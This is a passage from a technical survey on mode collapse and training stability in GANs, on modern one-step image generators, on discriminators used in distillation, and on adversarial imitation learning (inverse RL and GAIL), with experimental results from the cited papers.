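Nobody can list every kind of face or bedroom, so researchers often use an artificial dataset called Stacked MNIST to measure how much a generator leaves out. Each image consists of three random handwritten digits, one in each of the red, green and blue channels, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. A classifier trained to recognise digits labels each channel of every generated image, and the score is the number of combinations that appear at least once.

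Metz and colleagues generated 25,600 images from each model, about 26 per combination. Reasonably large GANs produced all 1,000 combinations without any remedy, so the team had to use small networks to see an effect. Ten steps of unrolling raised the average count from 31 to 327 when the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, and from 628 to 817 when it was half. Stacked MNIST therefore measures omission only in a particular setup, and counts from different architectures aren't comparable. The count also ignores imbalance, because a combination that appears once adds as much to it as one that appears a thousand times, so most papers also report the KL divergence between the generated combinations and an even spread.

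Lost variety is much harder to detect in ordinary photographs. Metz and colleagues trained the same GAN on CIFAR-10 with zero, one, five and ten steps of unrolling, and the samples looked equally good. They then searched for the noise vectors that made each generator reproduce training images most closely. The GAN with ten steps came closest for 61% of the images, and the GAN without unrolling for 0.6%. Leaving out rare kinds of data can make samples look better, because the remaining kinds are more typical and all of the generator's capacity can go to producing them.

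### Showing the discriminator several images at once

If collapse happens because the discriminator scores images one at a time, it might help to show it several together. The method of Salimans and colleagues, minibatch discrimination, tells the discriminator how closely each image resembles the others in its batch. The discriminator first computes a list of features for image $x_i$, and a further set of learned weights turns these into several short vectors $M_{i,1}, M_{i,2}, \dots$ For each position $b$ in this list, the network then calculates

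$$o(x_i)_b = \sum_j \exp\left(-\lVert M_{i,b} - M_{j,b} \rVert_1\right),$$

where the sum runs over the batch and the norm adds up the absolute differences. Two identical images contribute 1 to the sum, and two very different ones contribute almost nothing. In a batch of 64 copies of one face, every sum is 64. The discriminator adds these sums to the image's own features before deciding whether it is real. Real and generated images go through in separate batches, so unusually high sums give a collapsed generator away.

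PacGAN is simpler. Its discriminator receives a pack of $m$ images, either all real or all generated, and classifies the pack as a whole. Only the discriminator's input layer has to be larger.

Lin and colleagues explain why packing penalises omission with an example that uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. The real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One generator spreads its samples evenly between 0.2 and 1, so it misses a fifth of the data. Another covers the whole range but produces numbers below one half too rarely, with a density of 0.6 there and 1.4 above. Both are at a distance of 0.2 from the data, so a discriminator that estimates this distance from single samples can't tell which is worse. Packing separates them:

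| Samples per pack | Generator that omits a fifth of the data | Generator that is only uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

A pack that contains any number below 0.2 must be real, and larger real packs are more likely to contain one. Lin and colleagues proved a general version of this result for total variation distance, but not for the Jensen–Shannon divergence used in the original GAN.

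On Stacked MNIST, a standard DCGAN produced 79 combinations on average, and the same network with packs of two produced all 1,000 in each of ten runs. Lin and colleagues also repeated the experiment of Metz and colleagues with small discriminators:

| Method | Combinations, discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | Combinations, discriminator half the generator's size |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 79 | 488 |
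| Unrolled GAN, ten steps | 327 | 817 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 264 | 837 |
| PacGAN, packs of two | 485 | 841 |
| PacGAN, packs of four | 667 | 820 |

The figures for unrolling come from Metz and colleagues, who trained for only a fifth as long, so the table can't show that packing is better than unrolling. The comparison with DCGAN is fair, and packing clearly helped in that case. The extra parameters don't explain the gain, because Lin and colleagues varied the number of parameters tenfold in another test, on 25 clusters in a plane, with little effect. Minibatch discrimination was less reliable. In the experiment where packing found all 1,000 combinations, minibatch discrimination found 25, fewer than the unmodified DCGAN.

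### What a discriminator of limited size can miss

The proof that a GAN's equilibrium reproduces the data assumes a discriminator of unlimited capacity. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) showed that a finite discriminator can fail to detect a severe loss of variety. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a discriminator with $p$ parameters cannot distinguish the real distribution, by more than a margin $\varepsilon$, from one that contains only about $p/\varepsilon^2$ different images.

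To see why, suppose a generator produces only $m$ images, drawn at random from the real ones. For any one discriminator, the average score over these images is close to the average over all real images, just as a random sample of voters gives a good estimate of an election result. The chance of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially with $m\varepsilon^2$. The logarithm of the number of noticeably different discriminators that a network with $p$ parameters can represent grows roughly in proportion to $p$. Once $m\varepsilon^2$ is somewhat larger than $p$, it is therefore very likely that the two averages differ by at most about $\varepsilon$ for every one of these discriminators, so none of them can reliably detect the lack of variety. More training data would not help, because the limit is the discriminator's capacity.

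A low loss therefore doesn't prove a close match, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, also notes. The theorem shows that a generator with little variety could go undetected, but not that training produces one. The bound is also very loose. The DCGAN discriminator that Lin and colleagues used on Stacked MNIST had 4.3 million parameters, so with a margin of 0.1, $p/\varepsilon^2$ is about 430 million images, far more than most training sets contain.

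Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, therefore estimated how many different images real GANs produce. They used the birthday paradox: in a group of just 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. In general, a sample from $N$ equally likely outcomes probably contains a duplicate once its size reaches about $\sqrt{N}$. Their test has three steps:

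1. Generate a batch of $s$ images.
2. Let software pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at these pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.

If batches of size $s$ contain duplicates at least half the time, the generator probably produces no more than about $s^2$ distinct images. The software may miss some duplicates, in which case the true number is lower.

For a DCGAN trained on CelebA, which contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, batches of about 400 faces were enough to find a duplicate. This suggests that the generator could produce fewer than 160,000 distinct faces, less than the number of training photographs. The duplicated faces didn't closely match any training photograph, so the generator had not simply memorised its data. For ALI, a GAN that also trains a network to map images back to noise, finding a duplicate took batches of 1,000, which suggests about a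 million distinct faces. Arora and Zhang also tested a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 that takes the class as an input. Finding a duplicate took batches of 500 for aeroplanes but only 50 for cars or frogs, which suggests about 2,500 distinct images for each of those two classes.

The test can underestimate variety when a generator strongly favours a few images. If one image makes up 10% of the output, a batch of 20 will often contain it twice, however varied the rest is. Arora and Zhang reply that such a preference would itself be a failure. The test also depends on human judgement and doesn't work on blurry images, so they couldn't use it to compare GANs with variational autoencoders.

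Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of different sizes. The estimated number of distinct faces grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, as expected if the discriminator's capacity limits variety. They called this a crude first test. Packing also reduced near-duplicates. With the smallest discriminator Lin and colleagues tried on CelebA, every batch of 1,024 faces from an ordinary DCGAN contained a near-duplicate. When the discriminator received images in packs of two, a third of the batches did.

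### Scoring a fake against a real image

Even a discriminator of unlimited capacity can leave a generator stuck in a collapsed state. Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020), in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, studied the loss as a function of the positions of the generated samples, assuming that the discriminator always gives its best response. They compared the original loss with a relativistic one, which pairs each generated sample $y_i$ with a real sample $x_i$ and considers only the difference between their scores:

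$$\max_f\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(f(x_i) - f(y_i)\big)$$

The discriminator $f$ tries to score each real sample above its generated partner, and the generator tries to prevent this.

With two real points and two generated ones, the generator's loss can take these values (for the original loss, they are half of $V$):

| Position of the generated points | Original loss | Relativistic loss |
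|---|---|---|
| On different real points | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Both on the same real point | −0.477 | −0.347 |
| One on its real partner, the other on neither | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| Neither on a real point | 0 | 0 |

Suppose both generated points sit on $x_1$. Under the original loss, the best discriminator gives this position a probability of one third of being real, since it holds one real point and two fakes, and the loss is −0.477. To cover $x_2$, one of the fakes has to move away from $x_1$. As soon as it does, the discriminator can identify it with certainty, and the loss rises to −0.347. The loss falls to −0.693 only when the fake reaches $x_2$. The collapsed state is therefore a local minimum, and small steps that lower the loss can't escape it.

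Under the relativistic loss, the fake paired with $x_2$ can leave $x_1$ without raising the generator's loss. The discriminator already separates this pair perfectly by scoring $x_2$ far above $x_1$, so moving the fake elsewhere cannot improve the separation. The loss stays at −0.347 as the fake moves and then drops to −0.693.

Sun and colleagues proved that with $n$ real points the original loss has $n^n - n!$ such bad local minima, one for every way of placing all the fakes on real points with at least one repeat. Ten points give almost ten billion. The relativistic loss has none, because the fakes can move from any arrangement to a perfect match along some path on which the loss never rises.

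*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference by where the discriminator's decision boundaries lie. An ordinary discriminator may separate all the real images from all the fakes with a single boundary, so the generator only has to move its fakes just across that boundary, wherever that is easiest. Comparing fakes with individual real images keeps a boundary near each real image.

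But gradient descent won't necessarily follow such a path. In the example with two points, the path is flat until the very end, so the gradient gives no direction to follow. The perfect match is also just a memorised copy of the training set. The argument is therefore better evidence that the original loss can trap a generator than that the relativistic loss will free it. Huang and colleagues proved that relativistic training doesn't always converge without a penalty on the discriminator's slope. With penalties on both real and generated images, their relativistic GAN produced all 1,000 combinations on Stacked MNIST, compared with 693 for the original loss.

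### Repetition under stable training

Omitting kinds of data and repeating similar outputs may need different remedies. Lin, Huang and Liu (2026) argue in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* that gradient penalties mainly prevent the first problem, and that a generator can still map large regions of noise to nearly the same output. They call this many-to-one collapse.

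In one experiment with data spread evenly around a continuous ring, the R1 penalty raised the GAN's recall from 0.754 to 0.948, but its coverage only from 0.336 to 0.372. Both scores are the fraction of real points with a generated point nearby. For recall, "nearby" depends on the spacing of the generated points, so a few scattered samples can account for a long stretch of the ring. For coverage, it depends on the spacing of the real points, so a stretch with few generated samples counts as mostly uncovered. The GAN with R1 reached nearly the whole ring but concentrated its samples on short arcs.

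Lin, Huang and Liu added a third network, which tries to identify which noise vector in the batch produced a generated sample. The generator is trained to make this task easier, which it can't do if different noise vectors give the same output. Coverage on the ring rose to 0.851 without R1 and 0.841 with it. Huang and colleagues' relativistic loss did not fix mode collapse on the artificial data.

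The effect on photographs was smaller. On CIFAR-10, the extra network raised StyleGAN2's coverage from 0.637 to 0.731, while recall hardly changed. Modern GAN training commonly uses data augmentation, which shows the discriminator randomly altered versions of the images. With augmentation, the extra network raised coverage only from 0.780 to 0.784. Lin, Huang and Liu think that augmentation hides many-to-one collapse without fixing it. But they didn't directly measure how the generator maps noise to images, and the coverage scores are equally consistent with augmentation having removed most of the problem.

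Mapping many noise vectors to the same output isn't always harmful. A generator that turns 256 random numbers into a point in a plane must do this, yet its points can still have exactly the right distribution. For this reason, Lin, Khetan and colleagues defined mode collapse by what a generator produces, regardless of which noise produced it.

### Collapse without an adversary

Models with no discriminator can also collapse. In *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models*, Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) studied models that gradually turn noise into data by following a differential equation. They found that these models can collapse through two mechanisms, depending on the loss.

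The first appears when training minimises the reverse KL divergence, $\text{KL}(p_g \,\|\, p_{\text{data}})$, a common choice when researchers have a formula for the relative probabilities of outcomes but no examples. This divergence averages over the model's own samples, so it penalises omissions only lightly. A model that reproduces half of the data perfectly and omits the other half has a divergence of just $\log 2$. Brandon and colleagues analysed a simple linear model that was capable of covering every mode. It did so from some random starting points, but from others it settled into a stable state that omitted some modes.

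The second mechanism occurs in flow matching, a method closely related to the diffusion models that now dominate image generation. When the model is linear, the loss has no stable collapsed state, but the model learns the modes one after another, and smaller modes take longer. If training stops too early, the model misses the rarest kinds of data, which it would have learned with longer training. Brandon and colleagues saw the same delay in nonlinear models. Language models trained on a reward can also lose variety, even if the reward model never changes.

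## What stable training takes, and where GANs stand now

The researchers who built the most successful image GANs of the late 2010s had no complete remedy for circling or collapse, so they managed both with careful tuning and a growing collection of tricks.

In 2018 Brock, Donahue and Simonyan trained BigGAN on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, with much larger networks and batches than earlier GANs. Training still collapsed in its later stages, as they describe in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. Constraining the discriminator more tightly prevented the collapse but made the images much worse, so they let the collapse happen and used a copy of the generator saved before it.

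Tero Karras and colleagues at Nvidia developed StyleGAN's techniques over several versions. A small network turns the noise into a "style" vector, which adjusts every layer of the generator. The R1 penalty keeps training stable but can reduce variety, so the discriminator also receives a measure of how much the images in a batch differ. In an earlier GAN from the same group, adding this measure raised the number of Stacked MNIST combinations the generator produced only from 857 to 881.

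So many additions make it hard to tell why a GAN works. Lucic and colleagues compared GAN loss functions and found that none was consistently best. Most could reach similar scores with enough tuning and enough restarts from different random parameters. When a paper reported a better loss function, the improvement might therefore have come from a longer search for good settings.

### Why diffusion models took over

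A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In one common version, training mixes a photograph $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_s = (1-s)x_0 + s\epsilon$, where $s$ lies between 0 and 1, and a network $f$ learns to recover the photograph by minimising

$$\lVert f(x_s, s) - x_0 \rVert^2.$$

Many photographs could have produced the same noisy image, so when the noise is heavy the network predicts a blurred average, as in Lotter's video frames. Diffusion models avoid the blur by generating in many small steps. They start from pure noise, move slightly towards the predicted average and predict again. Each step leaves fewer plausible photographs, so the average gradually sharpens into a single image.

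The target $x_0$ doesn't depend on an opponent, so training has no equilibrium to find or circle around. Leaving out part of the data also raises the loss, because a network that hasn't learned to model lizards does badly at removing noise from pictures of them. Dhariwal and Nichol's 2021 paper *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* reported an FID of 4.59 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, against 6.95 for BigGAN. Their diffusion model took 250 steps to generate each image, while a GAN needs only one.

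FID probably understates diffusion models' advantage in variety. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (Esmaeilzadeh, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues, 2026) compares StyleGAN-XL, a later and larger StyleGAN, with a diffusion model called EDM on CIFAR-10. StyleGAN-XL had a slightly better FID, 1.86 against 1.96, but its recall, a measure of variety, was 0.467, compared with 0.618 for EDM.

Huang and colleagues argue that GANs' reputation for unstable training also did lasting damage to research on them. Diffusion researchers adopted new network designs as they appeared, while StyleGAN without its tricks still resembled the DCGAN of 2015. Some of the performance gap between diffusion models and GANs may therefore exist because researchers neglected GAN network design.

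### R3GAN: a better loss and fewer tricks

R3GAN, which Huang and colleagues released in January 2025, was an attempt to replace the tricks with a better loss. It combines the relativistic loss, which compares each generated image with a real one, with both the R1 and the R2 penalty. On Stacked MNIST, with small networks, they compared four versions:

| Loss | Combinations produced, out of 1,000 | KL divergence from an even spread |
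|---|---|---|
| Relativistic, R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Original, R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic, R1 only | training diverged | – |
| Original, R1 only | training diverged | – |

Both versions that diverged have been proven to converge when training starts close enough to the equilibrium, but their random starting parameters were almost certainly too far away. With R1 alone, a powerful discriminator can be flat at the real images and very steep at the generated ones, where the generator gets its gradient. In each failed run, the discriminator's gradient at generated images exploded. No penalty strength from 0.1 to 100 prevented this, but adding R2 did.

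R1 alone is enough for some networks. Huang and colleagues removed ten features from StyleGAN2, including the style network and the measure of batch variety, and what remained still trained stably with R1. They then changed the loss and modernised the architecture in stages. At each stage, both networks had roughly 25 million parameters or slightly fewer, and trained on portraits of 256 by 256 pixels from a collection called FFHQ until the discriminator had seen five million real images:

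| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Ten features removed | 12.46 |
| Relativistic loss with R1 and R2 | 11.65 |
| Modern residual blocks | 9.95 |
| Wider blocks with grouped convolutions | 7.05 |

The new loss lowered FID by 0.81, and the new architecture lowered it by 4.60. Huang and colleagues argue that the architecture became usable only because the loss was stable. The table can't confirm this, because no stage combines the new architecture with the old loss.

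After longer training with tuned settings, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on the same portraits, against a published 3.78 for StyleGAN2. This margin is much wider than the one in the table, so some of it may come from the tuning, as Lucic and colleagues' results suggest. R3GAN's recall was also higher, at 0.49 against 0.43. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, it had a better FID than EDM (2.09 against 2.23) with one network pass instead of 79. Its recall there was 0.59, slightly below the roughly 0.63 typical of diffusion models. Huang and colleagues did not test it on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

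The loss alone was not enough to make training stable. Huang and colleagues also cut the learning rate from 0.0025 to 0.00005, switched off momentum (which carries part of each update over into the next) and used no normalisation layers. They warn that training often fails without a convergent loss, with a high learning rate or momentum, or with normalisation layers.

### Making GANs larger

Diffusion models improve fairly predictably as they grow, and researchers can usually train a large one with the settings that worked for a small one. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026; first released in September 2025) found in *Scalable GANs with Transformers* that GANs often diverge when scaled up with the same settings. Their model, GAT, builds its generator and discriminator from transformers, the architecture behind language models. Like many diffusion models, it works on compressed images. A separate network,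 trained beforehand, reduces a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels from 196,608 numbers to 4,096, and turns the generator's output back into pixels.

Hyun and colleagues attribute the divergence to the width of the layers. In a wider layer, each output sums more inputs, so the same change to every weight changes the output more. They therefore set the learning rate in inverse proportion to the width, so doubling the width halves the rate. With this rule, their GANs trained at four sizes, and the larger ones had better FIDs throughout most of training.

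GAT uses R3GAN's loss with a cheaper version of the penalties. Computing R1 exactly means differentiating a gradient, which is slow in a large network. GAT instead adds a little noise $\epsilon$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to each image and measures how much the discriminator's logit $a$ changes:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\big(a(x+\epsilon) - a(x)\big)^2\right] \approx \lVert \nabla_x a(x) \rVert^2$$

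For small $\epsilon$, the change in the logit is roughly $\epsilon \cdot \nabla_x a(x)$, whose average square is $\sigma^2$ times the squared slope.

Another problem was that the generator's early layers did so little that removing some of them barely changed the images. Hyun and colleagues made the generator produce intermediate images as well as a final one, and showed all of them to the discriminator, with more noise on the earlier ones. The largest GAT reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet after 60 passes through the data. MeanFlow, a one-step model related to diffusion models, had scored 3.43 after 240 passes.

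The same team improved on this in May 2026 with a model called CAT, described in *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026). The discriminator judged each intermediate image separately at its own resolution. These images were supposed to be rough drafts of the final one, but they drifted apart because each only had to look real by itself. The difference between a draft and the final image was often more than 80% as large as the final image. A penalty on these differences lowered the FID of a small model from 5.43 to 4.06. Showing the discriminator all the resolutions together, without the penalty, worked much worse, perhaps because the discriminator could then check whether the drafts matched instead of whether they looked real.

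The largest CAT reached an FID of 1.56, also in 60 passes. It did not need GAT's learning-rate rule, because Hyun and colleagues kept the discriminator small while enlarging the generator. Yet in a short test with a medium-sized generator, a larger discriminator improved FID from 5.11 to 4.28. It remains unclear how the two networks should be scaled together.

### One-step generators without a discriminator

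CAT's strongest rivals in 2026 also make an image in one pass, but they train without an opponent. One of them, W-Flow, appeared in the same month. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, describe a training step that works roughly as follows:

1. Generate a batch of images and draw a batch of real ones.
2. Find a low-cost way to match the two batches, in which each generated image $x$ may be matched with several real ones. Let $T_{\text{data}}(x)$ be the weighted average of its matches.
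3. Match the generated images with other generated images in the same way, which gives an average $T_g(x)$.
4. Take a small step from $x$ in the direction $T_{\text{data}}(x) - T_g(x)$, and train the generator to produce the result from the same noise.

The first average draws images towards the data, and subtracting the second keeps them from crowding together. In theory, if the averages covered the full distributions instead of batches, the direction would be zero for every image only when the generator matched the data. The targets are fixed within each step, so training the generator is an ordinary regression problem.

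W-Flow reached an FID of 1.29, and two methods from October 2026 went lower. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reached 1.19 by first training a network to remove noise at a single fixed level and then matching distributions much as W-Flow does. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (Liang, Huang and Ling, 2026) reached 1.05 with a method that prefers matches the generator can learn with small changes to its parameters.

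These methods resemble the generator that Dziugaite and colleagues trained against a fixed statistical test in 2015. The main difference is that these methods compare images using features from large pretrained networks instead of a simple formula. CAT also relies on such a network, because its discriminator learns to imitate the features that the pretrained image model DINOv2 computes for real images.

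At this level, FID says little about which images are better. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, calculated the FID of ImageNet's validation photographs, which are real but don't belong to the training set, and got 1.68. They also used the FID formula itself as a loss:

| Source of the images | What the generator trained against | FID |
|---|---|---|
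| GAT | Discriminator | 2.18 |
| Real validation photographs | – | 1.68 |
| CAT | Discriminator | 1.56 |
| W-Flow | Matched batches | 1.29 |
| Park and colleagues | Noise removal, then matched batches | 1.19 |
| Liang and colleagues | Matches chosen to be easy to learn | 1.05 |
| Yang and colleagues | FID itself | 0.72 |

Five generators in the table have a better FID than real photographs, although Yang and colleagues note that people can still easily tell generated images from real ones. They propose a broader measure that averages the distance used in FID over several pretrained networks, scaled so that the validation photographs score 1. Park and colleagues calculated it with five networks. Their own model scored 7.10 and W-Flow scored 11.07. Pixel MeanFlow scored 8.14, better than W-Flow, even though its FID of 2.15 was worse. The comparison included no GANs, so CAT's score on this measure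 is unknown.

Hyun and colleagues calculate, however, that training CAT took about a seventeenth as much computation as training improved MeanFlow, another one-step model. Park and colleagues report about a thirteenth for their model, though the two teams may not have counted in the same way. GANs are therefore competitive again at one-step generation, though they no longer have the lowest FID. The evidence comes mostly from ImageNet, where the task is to generate an image of one of 1,000 kinds of object.

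### Discriminators in distillation

Discriminators have been more widely useful as part of other methods. Distillation, for example, trains a "student" model to produce in one or a few steps what a diffusion model, the "teacher", produces in many. A discriminator keeps the student from producing blurred averages. Training the discriminator on real photographs can also correct errors that the student would otherwise copy from the teacher.

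Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Di[M]O*, combined the two signals. Their teacher represents an image as a sequence of tokens, each chosen from a fixed vocabulary of image fragments. It learned to fill in hidden tokens, and it generates an image by starting with all of them hidden and filling them in over several steps. The student fills them all in at once. One round of training works like this:

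1. The student reads a partly random starting sequence and gives a probability for every possible token at each position. The computer draws a token for each position from these probabilities.
2. It hides some of these tokens again. The teacher predicts the hidden ones, and so does an auxiliary network that has trained on the student's own output. The difference between their predictions shows how the student's images depart from the teacher's, and gives the distillation gradient.
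3. For the discriminator, the computer goes back to the student's probabilities. Each token $j$ has an embedding $E_j$, a list of numbers that represents it inside the teacher. If the student gives token $j$ the probability $p_j$, the computer calculates the average $\tilde e = \sum_j p_j E_j$ for each position.
4. It hides some of these averages, and some of the embeddings of a real image, and runs both sequences through a frozen copy of the teacher. Small trainable networks read the teacher's internal features and judge which sequence is real.
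5. These small networks learn to judge better. The student learns from the distillation gradient and the non-saturating GAN loss together, and the auxiliary network trains on the student's latest output.

Step 3 is necessary because gradients can't pass through a random choice of token. An average of embeddings changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the discriminator's gradient can reach the student. However, the discriminator then judges a blend that may not correspond to any actual token. Zhu and colleagues show that the resulting error shrinks in proportion to the total probability of all tokens except the most likely one. The error is small for their student, which usually concentrates its probability on a few tokens, but would be larger for a model that spread it over many. The distilled model reached an FID of 1.56 on ImageNet in one step, the same as CAT.

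A discriminator with pretrained features seems to help much more than one trained from scratch. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) describes adding various discriminators to the training of a diffusion model. Those trained from scratch left FID at about 33, roughly the same as without a discriminator, while those built on frozen pretrained networks tended to lower it to between 28.6 and 31.0.

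*ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, October 2026) showed that a discriminator can also provide the whole training signal. The method distills SDXL, a widely used text-to-image model, into one step by starting from a copy of SDXL and training it with a GAN loss alone. Of the seven earlier methods it was compared with, six combined a GAN loss with at least one other loss, and the seventh used an adversarial form of distillation. ROAD's FID was 11.03, against 19.01 for DMD2, one of the best-known earlier methods, and 19.29 for SDXL itself. But on a model that predicts human preferences, ROAD scored only slightly above SDXL (28.58 against 28.33) and well below a method that had trained on a reward (29.97).

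ROAD needed several remedies from earlier GANs. A standard transformer discriminator collapsed, but one with limits on its steepness did not. Li and colleagues also had to adapt R1 because their discriminator scores different parts of an image separately. Penalising only the slope of the average score lets steep slopes in opposite directions cancel out. Penalising every score's slope improved FID from 12.08 to 11.03.

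Even so, early versions improved quickly and then slowly got worse. The discriminator read the features of a frozen image network through a random mixture that Li and colleagues drew once, at the start. After training, its scores for real and generated images differed by about 5 on average. With a new random mixture, the difference fell to about zero. The discriminator had learned to tell the images apart only through the mixture it trained with, and the remaining flaws in the generated images were harder to detect through that mixture than through a new one. Standard data augmentation barely helped. Drawing a new mixture every 5,000 steps stopped the decline and lowered the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08. Li and colleagues still check the generator every 500 steps and keep the copy with the best FID.

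## The discriminator as a learned reward

A discriminator can also train a policy that acts in the world, by supplying a reward that nobody knows how to write down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, lane changes and the safety of pedestrians. They could drive competently but did not believe they could weight these factors correctly. It is easier to demonstrate good driving and have a computer infer a reward from the demonstration. Their method for doing this, published ten years before GANs, already had a GAN's basic structure.

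### Inferring a reward from an expert

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Too many rewards qualify, including a reward of zero for everything, which makes every policy optimal.

Abbeel and Ng narrowed the choice by looking for rewards that favour the expert over other policies. They assumed that the reward in state $s$ is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. In driving, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another. A policy's expected total reward is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ adds up the features the policy is expected to encounter, with later ones counting for less. If the learner's $\mu$ matches the expert's, both earn the same total whatever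 the weights are. Their algorithm works towards such a match:

1. Start with a random policy and estimate its $\mu$.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if this margin is small enough.
4. Otherwise, train a new policy by reinforcement learning on the reward with these weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 trains a linear classifier to separate the expert from the learner's policies, and step 4 trains the learner to get a high score from that classifier. Unlike a GAN's discriminator, the classifier has to separate the expert from every policy so far, not just the latest, so the learner can't keep returning to an old strategy. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop stops after a limited number of rounds and that a random mixture of the policies then performs almost as well as the expert. But each round requires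 a full run of reinforcement learning. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Paul Christiano later compared this loop with a proposal for supervising AI.

In a driving simulator, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm imitated all five. But an algorithm can match an expert without finding the expert's true reward. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, yet the learned weights gave a small bonus for collisions.

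### Generative adversarial imitation learning

The simplest way to imitate an expert is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Small mistakes take the network into states that the expert never visited, where it makes larger mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it scores whole sequences of behaviour, but it is slow. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) made it practical for larger problems by replacing the linear classifier with a neural network and the full run of reinforcement learning with a single update.

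Their method, GAIL, compares the pairs of states and actions that the expert and the policy encounter. If $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert $\pi_E$, the objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

(In the paper, $D$ has the opposite meaning.) The first two terms are a GAN's value function, so with an optimal discriminator the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its own pairs and the expert's. The entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how random the policy's actions are, and Ho and Ermon set its weight $\lambda$ to zero in all but one task. Each round has three steps:

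1. Run the policy in its environment and record the states and actions.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator, using these pairs and the expert's.
3. Give each of the policy's pairs the reward $-\log(1-D(s,a))$, and update the policy by reinforcement learning.

Step 3 can't use the discriminator's gradient in the way a GAN's generator does. Between an action and the next state lies a simulator or the physical world, which the method treats as a black box with no derivatives. An action also affects every later state, so its own score isn't enough to judge it. The policy gradient solves both problems:

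$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $Q(s,a)$ for the total reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$. The update makes actions with a high $Q$ more likely. The discriminator contributes only numbers, which indicate how suspicious the policy's behaviour looked but not which detail made it look that way. The comparison with counterfeiters and police therefore fits GAIL better than it fits a GAN. Because this gradient is noisy, Ho and Ermon used TRPO, a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy.

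They tested GAIL on simulated bodies and on Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target. The experts were policies trained on the true reward, and each demonstration contained about 50 state–action pairs. Higher scores are better:

| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
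| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −10.97 | −67.23 | −4.09 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.76 | −8.25 | −4.09 |

GAIL needed far fewer demonstrations than behavioural cloning to control the simulated bodies. On Reacher it did worse than behavioural cloning, and with four demonstrations it scored below a random policy, which got −43. GAIL also needs a lot of practice. The humanoid took 75 million simulated steps, and Ho and Ermon say GAIL generally needed about as many steps as training the expert on the true reward.

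GAIL also inherits the problem of a discriminator that is too good. If the discriminator confidently rejects everything the policy does, all actions get nearly the same reward, which no longer separates better actions from worse ones. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) describes this as a particular risk early in training, when the policy's movements are still far from the expert's. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*, use a reward based on optimal transport between the policy's movements and the expert's, which is similar to the approach used in the Wasserstein GAN.

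### Reading a reward off the discriminator

When GAIL succeeds completely, its discriminator outputs one half for every state and action. Every action then earns the same reward, so a new policy trained on this discriminator would learn nothing. Before that point, the discriminator's scores can't serve as a lasting measure of what is good because they change whenever the policy does.

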